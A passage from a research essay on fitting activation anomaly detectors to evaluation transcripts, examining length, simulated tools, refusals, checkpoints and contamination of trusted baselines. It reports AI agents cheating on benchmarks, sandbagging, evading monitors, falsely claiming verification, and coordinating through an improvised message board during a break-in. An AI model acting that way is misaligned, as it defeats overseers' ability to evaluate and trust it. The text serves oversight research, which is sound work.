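As with SciQ, activations separated two groups that a distance score ranked badly in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026). Saghir fitted a distance score to ordinary text and tested whether it ranked toxic or otherwise unusual text as more anomalous. The score used nine features that summarise how a small model's activations change from layer to layer. On a set of hateful posts, a classifier trained on the same features with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance score got 0.444, which means it rated the hateful posts as slightly more normal than the ordinary ones.

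The centre of the hateful group did lie farther from the trusted average, but the group was also more tightly packed. For any group $G$ with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, the average squared distance from the trusted average $\mu$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{average of } D^2 = (\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C).$$

The first part measures how far the group's centre is from the trusted set's centre, and the second measures how spread out the group is. For the trusted set itself, the first part is zero and the second equals the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, if the misconduct examples have 90% of the trusted set's spread, their centre must be more than 20 standard deviations away for their average squared distance to match that of the trusted examples.

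This suggests that broad test suites have a drawback. Each new kind of test widens the trusted set, which prevents some false alarms but also makes any narrow kind of misconduct look compact by comparison. Saghir didn't vary the breadth of the trusted set, so the link to test suites is only an inference. The reversal also doesn't always occur. In ten earlier comparisons, five detectors ranked the groups correctly and the other five gave no clear result. Splitting the trusted set into clusters and scoring each input against its own cluster should reduce the problem.

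### Length

Length is the design choice with the most evidence behind it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes on labelled data to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on much longer ones, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

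| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

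How a probe failed depended on how it combined tokens. Averaging diluted a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Keeping only the highest scores avoided this, but gave a long harmless input many more chances to produce a high score by accident. Training on long inputs fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much, mostly because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. Averaging over short windows worked nearly as well without any long training examples.

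Both failures should carry over to anomaly detectors, because they come from the arithmetic of averages and maximums. In the invented coding session, a scan that scores 10 standard deviations above the other actions would raise the average over 200 actions by only 0.05. A detector that keeps the highest score has the opposite problem. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula: if each of $n$ independent chances has a false alarm rate of $p$, the whole session has a rate of

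$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A threshold that flags 5% of test runs lasting 20 actions will flag about 40% of harmless sessions lasting 200 actions, even when each action is as ordinary as those in the tests.

Length can also make a detector look better than it is. Saghir found that one distance score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when the messages compared were of similar length. On attempts to bypass a model's safety training, the same score fell from 0.836 to 0.455. The score based on the nine features instead rose with length matched, from 0.828 to 0.848 on spam and from 0.765 to 0.850 on bypass attempts, so the effect of length depends on the detector. These tests used small models and texts of at most 512 tokens.

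*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) provides the closest evidence for agents. It used Llama 3.1 8B as a customer service agent for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and fitted a detector to the 64 runs out of 660 in which the agent succeeded. The detector scored the activations before each action by their distance from the average for those successful runs, and kept the highest score in each run. It separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.787. Removing the part of the score that transcript length could predict lowered this to 0.679, so more than a third of the detector's improvement over chance came from length.

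Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, but failed shop runs were slightly shorter, so a developer can't correct for length with a single rule fitted to one kind of test. In most failures the agent gave up, which may be easier or harder to detect than misconduct.

A developer could reduce these problems by including some evaluation runs as long as real sessions. This should require fewer resources than it did for the Gemini probes if the detector stores one activation list per action instead of one per token. The model would still have to process the long inputs.

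### Tools and simulated users

Many agent evaluations use simulated tools. When the agent runs a command, another language model makes up the response, which takes less work than building a real system for every test. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Reflection AI measured how much this hurts the performance of labelled probes on its own model, Beam. The paper reports partial AUROC, which covers only false alarm rates up to 10% and is scaled so that guessing still gives 0.5.

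A probe trained on simulated tools scored 0.892 when tested on real ones, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on real tools. The difference (−0.012 before rounding) is small enough to be chance. When tested on simulated tools, the two probes scored practically the same. Simulated tools seem to be a good substitute for real ones, at least for this purpose.

The source of the conversations mattered much more. Reflection AI compared a probe trained only on its synthetic tests with one trained on a similarly sized mixture of those tests, deployment data and conversations from outside vendors. The mixture raised partial AUROC from 0.698 to 0.836 on deployment and vendor conversations, and lowered it by only 0.007 on the synthetic tests. So the synthetic tests lacked something important about real use that more realistic tools wouldn't have added.

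Even the probe trained on every source had uneven false alarm rates. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations, it flagged 2.5% of the synthetic ones and 6.9% of those from deployment. On one vendor's data the rate was 19.3%, though with wide uncertainty. But it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, presumably because ordinary coding looks much less like an attack than the difficult harmless cases used to set the threshold. An anomaly detector may not have such a low false alarm rate on ordinary coding, which could score highly just because it differs from those difficult cases.

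A fixed threshold can produce different false alarm rates even within one benchmark. Gao trained probes to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on one group of test cases. On another group from the same benchmark, the rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its harmless attempts set off the probe.

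In evaluations of customer service agents, another model usually plays the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in this role with an open model, the AUROC of a detector that compared the text of the runs fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activation detector rose from 0.781 to 0.810. This is encouraging for activation detectors, but the researchers appear to have fitted and tested each detector with the same simulated customer, so the result doesn't show that a baseline recorded with simulated customers would work with real ones.

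They also report that the baseline transfers imperfectly between domains. On their larger collection of runs, a detector fitted to one business ranked the other business's runs nearly as well as that business's own detector did, but they still recommend calibrating separately for each deployment. A detector can rank runs well in a new domain even if its old threshold no longer works there.

### System prompts

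A system prompt is standing instructions an operator places before the conversation, covering things like the assistant's role, the tools it can use and the topics it should avoid. Evaluations often run with a short system prompt or none, whereas a company's customer service assistant may have one that is several pages long.

There is very little evidence on how evaluation design affects a baseline. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of switching to a minimal prompt, though not with anomaly detectors. The AUROC of monitors transferred from another model changed by only about one point on a 100-point scale, while the AUROC of probes trained on the same model fell by more.

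An unfamiliar system prompt would likely have the same effect as an unfamiliar language. If all the trusted runs share one system prompt, a new one could produce a high score in every conversation that uses it. The detector would then flag almost all of one customer's traffic and hardly any of another's.

A lack of varied system prompts is one of the easier gaps to fill. The developer can add different system prompts to saved transcripts and run them through the model again to get new activations. The replies would still be those the model wrote under the old prompt, so it would be better to generate new replies for at least some of the tests. A developer that sells access to other businesses can't anticipate all their prompts, but it could collect a few hundred varied ones.

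### Strength of elicitation

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out what a model can do. They may give it hints, better tools or many attempts at each task, and sometimes they fine-tune a version that no longer refuses. Strong elicitation is good practice for finding the limit of a dangerous capability, but it also adds activity that only a determined expert could produce to the trusted baseline, where it counts as normal. With weaker elicitation, the first user to draw out the capability after release might set off the detector.

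No study has compared baselines built with different amounts of elicitation. Reflection AI's comparison of direct and adversarial requests is somewhat relevant. A probe trained on direct requests lost 0.007 in partial AUROC on adversarial ones, and a probe trained on adversarial requests lost 0.001 on direct ones. But unlike an anomaly detector, a probe can learn to ignore differences in style that are irrelevant to its task.

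Min and colleagues used an anomaly detector fitted only to harmless inputs. Attacks that added gibberish strings or told the model to ignore its rules caused the largest deviations in the first six layers, while plainly worded harmful requests caused theirs in the middle layers. Filling the trusted set with heavily engineered attack prompts might therefore make the detector less sensitive to odd wording in the early layers, while preserving more of its sensitivity to harmful content in the middle ones.

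A practical compromise would be to run strong elicitation for the release decision but fit the detector only to attempts that used ordinary prompts. In any case, the baseline should exclude runs from a version fine-tuned not to refuse, because they come from a different model.

### Refusals

Safety tests produce many refusals, and it is hard to decide whether to include them in the trusted set. Min and colleagues' detector flagged between 27% and 92% of plainly harmful requests, depending on the model, although the requests contained no tricks and the trusted set contained no attacks. The rate was 65% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 92% for the 14-billion-parameter version. The researchers suggest that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly.

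This detector is useful if the operator wants to know about harmful requests. But it reads only the prompt, so its score is the same whether the model then refuses or complies. An operator who cares about the model's behavior would get a false alarm every time the model correctly refused a request.

Adding refused requests to the trusted set should stop those alarms. It would also make harmful requests look normal to a detector that reads the end of the prompt, including requests the model goes on to answer. A detector that reads the end of the reply has a better chance of catching those cases, because a refusal and a harmful answer are very different texts. Chen and colleagues read activations at the end of the reply and included correct refusals in their trusted set, but they didn't report results without them.

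The mix of refusals and answers in the trusted set also matters, much as the mix of "true" and "false" did in SciQ. If every chemistry question in the trusted set comes from a weapons test and ends in a refusal, a helpful answer to a student's chemistry question will have no close match. Adding harmless questions on the same subjects that the model answers normally should help. These points are inferred from how the scores work, since nobody has varied the share of refusals and measured the result.

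### Tests run on an earlier checkpoint

Developers often keep training a model after evaluations begin, so the tests may have been run on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. That checkpoint's activations may not match those of the released version.

Several studies have measured how well labelled probes work after a model is trained further, with results from excellent to poor. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models to recognise unsafe prompts, then applied them unchanged to later versions. AUROC changed by at most 0.011 on versions trained to imitate another model, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on versions trained to follow instructions. *Represented but misread* (2026) also found little loss when probes read the text of the prompt to detect information about its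 authorship. At the last position, where the answer forms and which many anomaly detectors read, even new probes trained on each version often worked less well after the later training.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, seems to degrade old probes more. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's accuracy score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model trained on a coding reward. The score fell only to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, so about half the loss came from using an outdated probe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) found that the loss also depends on the type of probe. One type, trained early, still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

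For an anomaly detector, even the good results are weaker reassurance than they look. If further training moves all the activations by the same amount, a probe's AUROC doesn't change at all, but a distance score adds up the movement in every direction. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the shift needed to flag a typical normal input was about 14.5 standard deviations. Spread evenly over all the dimensions, that is only

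$$\frac{14.5}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.23$$

standard deviations in each. A change too small to affect any probe could therefore cause the detector to flag half of all normal conversations.

Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transfers probes to a new model using only unlabelled text, and finds that the simplest method, based on differences between group averages, works best. That method does less well on malicious instructions hidden in long inputs. *Relative Representations* reports that probes held up better under further fine-tuning when each activation was represented by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. This might also make an anomaly detector more stable, but nobody appears to have tried it.

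A developer has an easier option because it still has the transcripts. It can run them through the released model and fit the detector to the new activations. This removes the mismatch in activations, but the text would still come from the earlier checkpoint. Reflection AI tested something similar by running conversations written by a DeepSeek model through Beam and training a probe on Beam's activations. On conversations Beam had written, this probe scored 0.029 lower than one trained on Beam's own writing, the largest drop among the six shifts compared. An earlier checkpoint's writing should be much closer to the released model's than DeepSeek's is to Beam's, so the loss would probably be smaller.

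Recomputing activations can't correct for changes in the model's behavior. If the last weeks of training taught the model to ask before deleting files, the old transcripts will still show it deleting them without asking, and the detector will treat that as normal. The developer would have to repeat the affected tests on the released model.

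## What is in evaluation transcripts that should not count as normal?

Developers design many evaluations to elicit bad behaviour, and models sometimes misbehave unnoticed in other evaluations. Whether transcripts of bad behaviour contaminate the trusted set depends on the detector's purpose, because "trusted" can mean either that the developer has already examined the behaviour or that the behaviour is harmless.

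### Examined or harmless

Suppose a test shows that a model can write working attack code, but the developer releases it anyway because it judges its safeguards good enough. The transcripts of that test contain behaviour that the developer has examined but that isn't harmless.

A detector of untested capabilities needs its baseline to include the transcripts in which the model writes attack code. Without them, it would flag attack code after release, and a reviewer would spend time rediscovering a capability the developer already knew about. The same transcripts would contaminate the baseline of a misuse detector, which should contain only harmless behaviour. If a user then got the model to write attack code, the detector would give that conversation a low anomaly score.

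Removing the transcripts could also leave the misuse detector with no security work in its baseline, and it would then probably flag legitimate security work. An agent in a security test spends much of its time reading source code, compiling programs and working through error messages, as do people who defend software for a living. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 continued to help with harmless and dual-use security tasks while refusing malicious ones at about the same rate as other recent Claude models. Those harmless and dual-use tasks are part of normal traffic. The developer could add defensive tasks to the baseline, such as repairing a flaw.

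A developer could also fit two detectors to the stored activations from transcripts it has examined, one to all of them and the other to only those from harmless transcripts. If only the second detector flagged a conversation, the cause would probably be a danger the developer already knew about. If both flagged it, the conversation might involve something that no test had elicited. Nobody appears to have tried this. A distance score would need little extra computation, but someone would have to sort the transcripts into harmless and harmful, which is more difficult than it may seem.

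### Harm that the evaluators requested

Requested harm is the easiest to find because the developer knows which tests included harmful requests. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 covered malicious coding, misuse of agents that operate a computer, and automated influence campaigns. A well-trained model refuses most such requests, which prevents evaluators from seeing what it could do. The fully trained model refused to help with the influence campaigns, so Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual tendency to refuse.

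Evaluations on the most dangerous subjects often use helpful-only versions of a model. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, says that 597 of the 1,000 evaluation transcripts checked for signs of deliberate underperformance came from a helpful-only version, all on biological tasks.

The worst transcripts come from a different model than the released one. This is convenient for a misuse detector, because the developer should leave those transcripts out of the baseline anyway. It makes it harder to build a detector of untested capabilities, because the developer has examined the capability but has no recording of the released model using it. If the developer recomputed the activations on the released model, they might partly reflect how that model processes harmful replies it would not have written.

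Red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour, produces transcripts that are harder to sort. The model may resist for ten messages and give in on the eleventh. Labelling the conversation as a whole would mean either discarding the ten examples of resistance or keeping the one failure.

### Cheating that nobody noticed

Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what the task was meant to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50 to 96% of runs when three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) attempted three agent benchmarks. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, uses a broad definition that includes copying a solution from memory, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that the task is an evaluation. Not all of this is contamination, because few developers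 would want an alarm every time a model reasoned about how its code would be checked.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of cheating in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They audited 3,810 runs that had passed their benchmarks, and confirmed cheating only where the transcript showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real software projects. Within each company, they compared models only on tasks that all the models in the comparison had passed, so the number of tasks varies.

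| Model | Tasks compared | Confirmed cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

A task counts towards these rates if the model cheated in any passing attempt, so the share of transcripts that contain cheating could be lower. In most of the cheating on this benchmark, the agent looked up the official solution, which was still in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues warn that access to that history may have differed between models, so the recent fall doesn't prove that the newer models are more honest. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, they report rates of 0 to 13%. Rates differ between models and benchmarks, so a developer can't estimate contamination from last year's model or from a different test.

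Trusting only the runs that passed can increase the share of cheating in the baseline, because cheating is a way to pass. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, and Luo and colleagues had caught Fable 5 cheating on 12 of those.

An audit designed to protect a benchmark may use the wrong standard for choosing a detector's baseline. In one run, an agent opened a web page that returned only an introductory sentence. It then told the user that an artwork was number 17 on the page's list and that it had verified everything. The researchers didn't count this as reward hacking, since nothing showed that the agent received credit because of its false claims. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the transcript should not be in the baseline of a detector meant to catch a model misleading its users.

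People don't fully agree on which passes are legitimate either. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on 34 of them (87%). But most of the runs fell into the same category, so they would have agreed on about 83% by chance, as implied by their chance-corrected score of 0.25. The same researcher was stricter in all five disagreements.

The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face by models in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver. The evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them. Agents that were supposed to work alone had improvised a shared message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there during the incident came from those 198. A simple precaution would therefore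 be to leave out runs on tasks that no model is known to have solved honestly, which would have removed 22% of the tasks in this evaluation.

OpenAI says that in late May, well before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. A developer that counted those May transcripts as "examined" would have put them in the baseline before anyone understood them.

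The test setting also partly caused the behaviour. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A baseline recorded in the original setting would have included conduct far rarer in the product.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it hides capabilities during a test. Its transcripts distort the baseline by including the hiding as normal behavior and leaving out any use of those capabilities.

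*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a test of how well investigators could detect sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one model correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it had classified two of the five correctly.

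The underperforming models were hard to catch because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their transcripts looked like ordinary failures. A reviewer cleaning a trusted set would have little reason to remove those transcripts. Models can also conceal underperformance without such training. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected.

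The two distortions have opposite effects after release. If the model quietly does poor work for a user, the detector may score that as normal. But if the model uses the capability it had hidden, the detector may flag it, because the baseline contains no examples of that behavior. An anomaly detector could therefore be useful precisely when the evaluation result was wrong, but only if using the hidden capability changes the activations noticeably, which is far from certain.

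Taylor and colleagues also found that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in every underperforming model. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. The researchers caution that models with a trained-in password may be easier to restore than models that underperform without being trained to.

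After this training, a developer could rerun its tests and find out what the model can really do. It could then recompute the activations on the released model and add the new transcripts to the baseline for a detector of untested capabilities, but not to the baseline for a misuse detector.

### How much contamination hides an anomaly?

Contamination hides an anomaly by changing the detector's estimates of the average and the spread, an effect statisticians call masking. Suppose each transcript gets a single score. Normal transcripts have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, misconduct transcripts have a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation, and the detector flags anything more than 4 standard deviations above the normal mean. With a clean trusted set, the detector catches almost all the misconduct.

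Now let a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set be misconduct centred on $\Delta$. The fitted mean rises to $\varepsilon\Delta$ and the fitted variance to $1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$, so typical misconduct lies

$$z = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2}}$$

fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean. For $\Delta = 8$, the results are:

| Misconduct in the trusted set | Fitted mean | Fitted standard deviation | Distance of typical misconduct |
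| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.28 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 2.01 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.60 | 2.8 |

At 5% contamination, the distance falls below 4 and the detector misses typical misconduct. Its threshold corresponds to a score of 8.4 on the original scale, so it also raises almost no false alarms. Unusually few alarms may therefore be a sign of contamination.

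As misconduct becomes more extreme, $\Delta$ grows and $z$ approaches $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. This limit is also why 20 Swahili conversations were enough to stop most of the false alarms on Swahili. Once contamination reaches 5.9%, typical misconduct can't pass a threshold of 4, however extreme it is. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers per activation, half a percent contamination was enough to prevent detection.

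At the rates Goodfire reports, the detector could score honest runs as more anomalous than runs with reward hacking. If 96% of trusted runs contained some form of reward hacking, the centre of those runs could lie at most 0.2 standard deviations from the overall average, while the centre of the honest runs could lie up to 4.9 standard deviations from it.

These limits apply to whatever the detector stores, so the damage depends on how much of each transcript is bad. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes 169 research-agent runs that contain cheating. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is a cheat, and the median share of cheating commands is 0.6%. The researchers inserted the cheats in 128 of the runs, so natural cheating may be less sparse. Suppose 20% of a developer's transcripts contained cheating at that density. If the detector stored one activation list per transcript and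 the cheating affected it, contamination would be 20%, and the group's centre could lie at most 2 standard deviations from the average. If it stored one list per command, contamination would be 0.12% and the limit would be 29 standard deviations. The limit of 29 is slightly optimistic, because the cheat stays in the agent's context and may affect the activations for later commands.

A nearest-neighbour detector that uses the 10th closest example can still flag new misconduct when the trusted set contains up to nine close matches to it, however large the set is. With ten or more, the misconduct may look ordinary. A score that counts features absent from the trusted set is much more fragile, since one transcript containing the misconduct can be enough to hide it. If one run in 10,000 contained some kind of misconduct, a trusted set of 20,000 transcripts would have an 86% chance of including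 it at least once. The developer could treat a feature as normal only if it appears in, for example, five transcripts, but many rare and harmless features would then count as anomalous again.

The only direct test of contamination in mechanistic anomaly detection used images. Keenan and colleagues studied a classifier with a backdoor triggered by a faint overlaid image. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They added images with the trigger to the reference set and measured how well functional attribution, their method based on correlated losses, still detected the backdoor.

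| Contamination of the reference set | AUROC, best-matching class | AUROC, average over all examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.997 | 0.984 |
| Same trigger, 1% | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Same trigger, 2% | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Same trigger, 5% | 0.878 | 0.931 |
| Different trigger, 5% | 0.997 | 0.983 |

Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, but for the version that keeps the best-matching class, the chance that a random backdoored image looks more normal than a random clean one rose from 0.3% to 12.2%.

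That version was the best on a clean reference set but the worse of the two at 5% contamination, probably because the backdoor makes the classifier put every triggered image in the same class. The full reference set held 2,500 images, so 5% is about 125. If all of those were added to one class of roughly 250, they would make up about a third of it. Evaluation transcripts could have the same problem. Grouping them by task helps a detector handle variety, but it concentrates the cheating from a single leaky benchmark in one group. Contaminated transcripts could be 1% of the whole set and still make up most of the detector's reference data for a task such as software repair.

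The direction of these results probably carries over to language models better than the size of the effect does. Contamination by one mechanism should make that mechanism harder to detect in any kind of network. But every triggered image in the experiment used the same planted mechanism, whereas a language model can cheat in many ways. Keenan and colleagues used only verified clean examples in their language-model experiments, so nobody knows how fast performance would fall with contamination in language models.

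The reassuring result for a different trigger may be the least likely to carry over. It suggests that baseline transcripts in which a model looks up answers in a project's history wouldn't hide, say, tampering with a grading program, provided the two behaviors use separate mechanisms. Goodfire found evidence that the mechanisms may overlap. A single direction in the activations, computed from simple synthetic coding examples, accompanied reward hacking in general and was linked to concepts such as cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. If different kinds of cheating share that direction, including many transcripts of minor cheating in the baseline could make a detector less sensitive to serious cheating.

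Low-quality reference data can do as much damage as misconduct. When Keenan and colleagues added random noise to all the reference images, the strongest noise lowered the AUROC of the best-matching-class version to 0.717, while the version that averaged over all examples stayed at 0.985. The nearest equivalent in evaluations may be faulty tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports problems with refusals and tool use among 6,390 test transcripts.

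### Cleaning the baseline

The best time to deal with cheating is before the tests run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models from Poolside, reports that all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to cheating. Poolside removed the leaked solutions from the version histories, ran the tests, and then checked every run with a judge model built to detect known ways to cheat. After some manual review as well, it found no significant cheating.

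Repairs can fail. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the route an agent had used to read protected material, and replaying the agent's commands no longer worked. But another copy of the material remained on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. The developer therefore has to rerun the repaired test and check the new transcripts before replacing the old ones.

CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, warns that reading existing transcripts by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating. If 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 37% chance of seeing none of it. If 0.1% do, the chance is 90%. CAISI instead had a language model search its old evaluation logs. The search found agents that had obtained solutions they weren't supposed to have and agents that had gamed the grader. People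 then confirmed the cases where the cheating had succeeded.

Probes are a faster way to screen transcripts, and the activations are already stored. Goodfire reports that its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and generalise well beyond their training data. Results for deception are less encouraging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work in which probes behaved differently between models and struggled to generalise across types of deception. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a deception probe correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but it also raised false alarms on honest models that the first team had trained to have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

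Screening with probes removes only the misconduct that a probe can recognise. The developer could run the same probe on live traffic and catch that misconduct without an anomaly detector. The anomaly detector is meant to catch what the probe misses, but examples of that remain in the trusted set. Slow, expensive screening is more useful here, because a team of reviewers can spend a day on a suspicious transcript before release but can't do the same for a million conversations a day.

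Robust statistics let the developer fit the detector without first identifying the bad transcripts. In the one-number example, the developer could replace the mean with the median and estimate the spread from the typical distance to the median. At 5% contamination, misconduct centred on 8 would then lie about 7.5 standard deviations from the centre instead of 3.8. For vectors, a standard method called the minimum covariance determinant searches for the half of the examples that form the tightest cloud and computes the centre and covariance from that half.

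The method needs a lot of data because the chosen half of the transcripts must outnumber the dimensions. With 4,096 activations, that means more than 8,000 transcripts, and a stable estimate would take several times as many. The method also assumes that most examples are clean, which may not be true given Goodfire's figures. It can't distinguish misconduct from a rare but harmless kind of conversation. The 20 Swahili examples that fixed a detector's false alarms are the kind of small, distant group that a robust estimate ignores, so the false alarms would probably return.

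Another group of methods adjusts the threshold. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study conformal tests, which flag an input when few reference examples score as high as it does. Let $\alpha$ be the target false alarm rate, $n_0$ the number of clean reference examples and $n_1$ the number of outliers among them. Let $F_1$ be the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the threshold. They prove that

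$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F_1).$$

Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 5% and the reference set contains 990 clean examples and 10 outliers. If all 10 outliers score above the threshold, only 40 clean examples do, so the false-alarm rate on clean examples is 4.0%. Contamination of this kind makes the detector raise fewer false alarms but miss more real outliers. The effect is largest when the target rate is below the contamination rate. With a 1% target and 5% contamination, outliers could fill the top 1% of the reference scores, which would put the threshold among the scores of the outliers it is supposed to catch.

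The obvious remedy is to delete the highest-scoring reference examples. Bashari and colleagues compared this remedy with alternatives on six image datasets. The table gives their average results for a 1% target and 5% contamination.

| Treatment of the reference set | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cleaning | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Delete the top-scoring 5% | 4.16 | 3.6% |
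| Label the top-scoring 50 and delete only real outliers | 1.79 | 0.8% |
| Label a random 50 and keep only the clean ones | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Delete every outlier (needs perfect knowledge) | 1.96 | 0.9% |

Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of examples caught the most outliers, but only because it also deleted unusual normal images, which pushed the threshold too low. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples came close to perfect cleaning. Using 50 random examples as the whole reference set caught no outliers, because a new input can at best rank first among 51, which is the top 2% and not extreme enough to be flagged.

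A budget of 50 labels is attractive to a developer because a small team could read 50 transcripts properly. The method is less likely to work if misconduct doesn't score highly, as with the hateful posts in Saghir's tests. Reviewers would then spend their labels on odd but harmless transcripts. If the misconduct scored lower than normal transcripts, $F_1$ could exceed $1-\alpha$, and the bound would allow more false alarms than the target. Fifty labels is also small compared with the number of transcripts that could contain misconduct, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000.

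Cleaning the reference set in this way corrects only the threshold. Bashari and colleagues fitted the detector on a separate dataset with the same rate of contamination, and even their "perfect" cleaning did not change that dataset. A developer would have to clean both sets, or masking would still affect the scores.

A developer can still use the transcripts it removes from the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a developer with examples of anomalous behaviour can compare new inputs with those as well, and treat a strong correlation as a second warning sign. A confirmed case of cheating would then help the detector recognise similar cases, whereas leaving it in the trusted set would make them harder to detect.

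## Would real traffic, or no baseline at all, work better?

Evaluation transcripts record what testers asked the model to do, no matter how carefully a developer cleans them. Users' own conversations are a better guide to normal use, but a new model has none before its release. OpenAI addresses this by replaying conversations from an earlier model, and the replays could also supply a detector's baseline. Another approach is to look for the effects of training in the model's weights, which reduces but does not eliminate the need for reference examples.

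### Replaying conversations from an earlier model

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has five steps, as Williams and colleagues describe it:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
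4. Count how often each known kind occurs, using fixed grading instructions. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to live conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with results from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For prohibited content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

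Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers revised these forecasts after the release but before looking at the live results.

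| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
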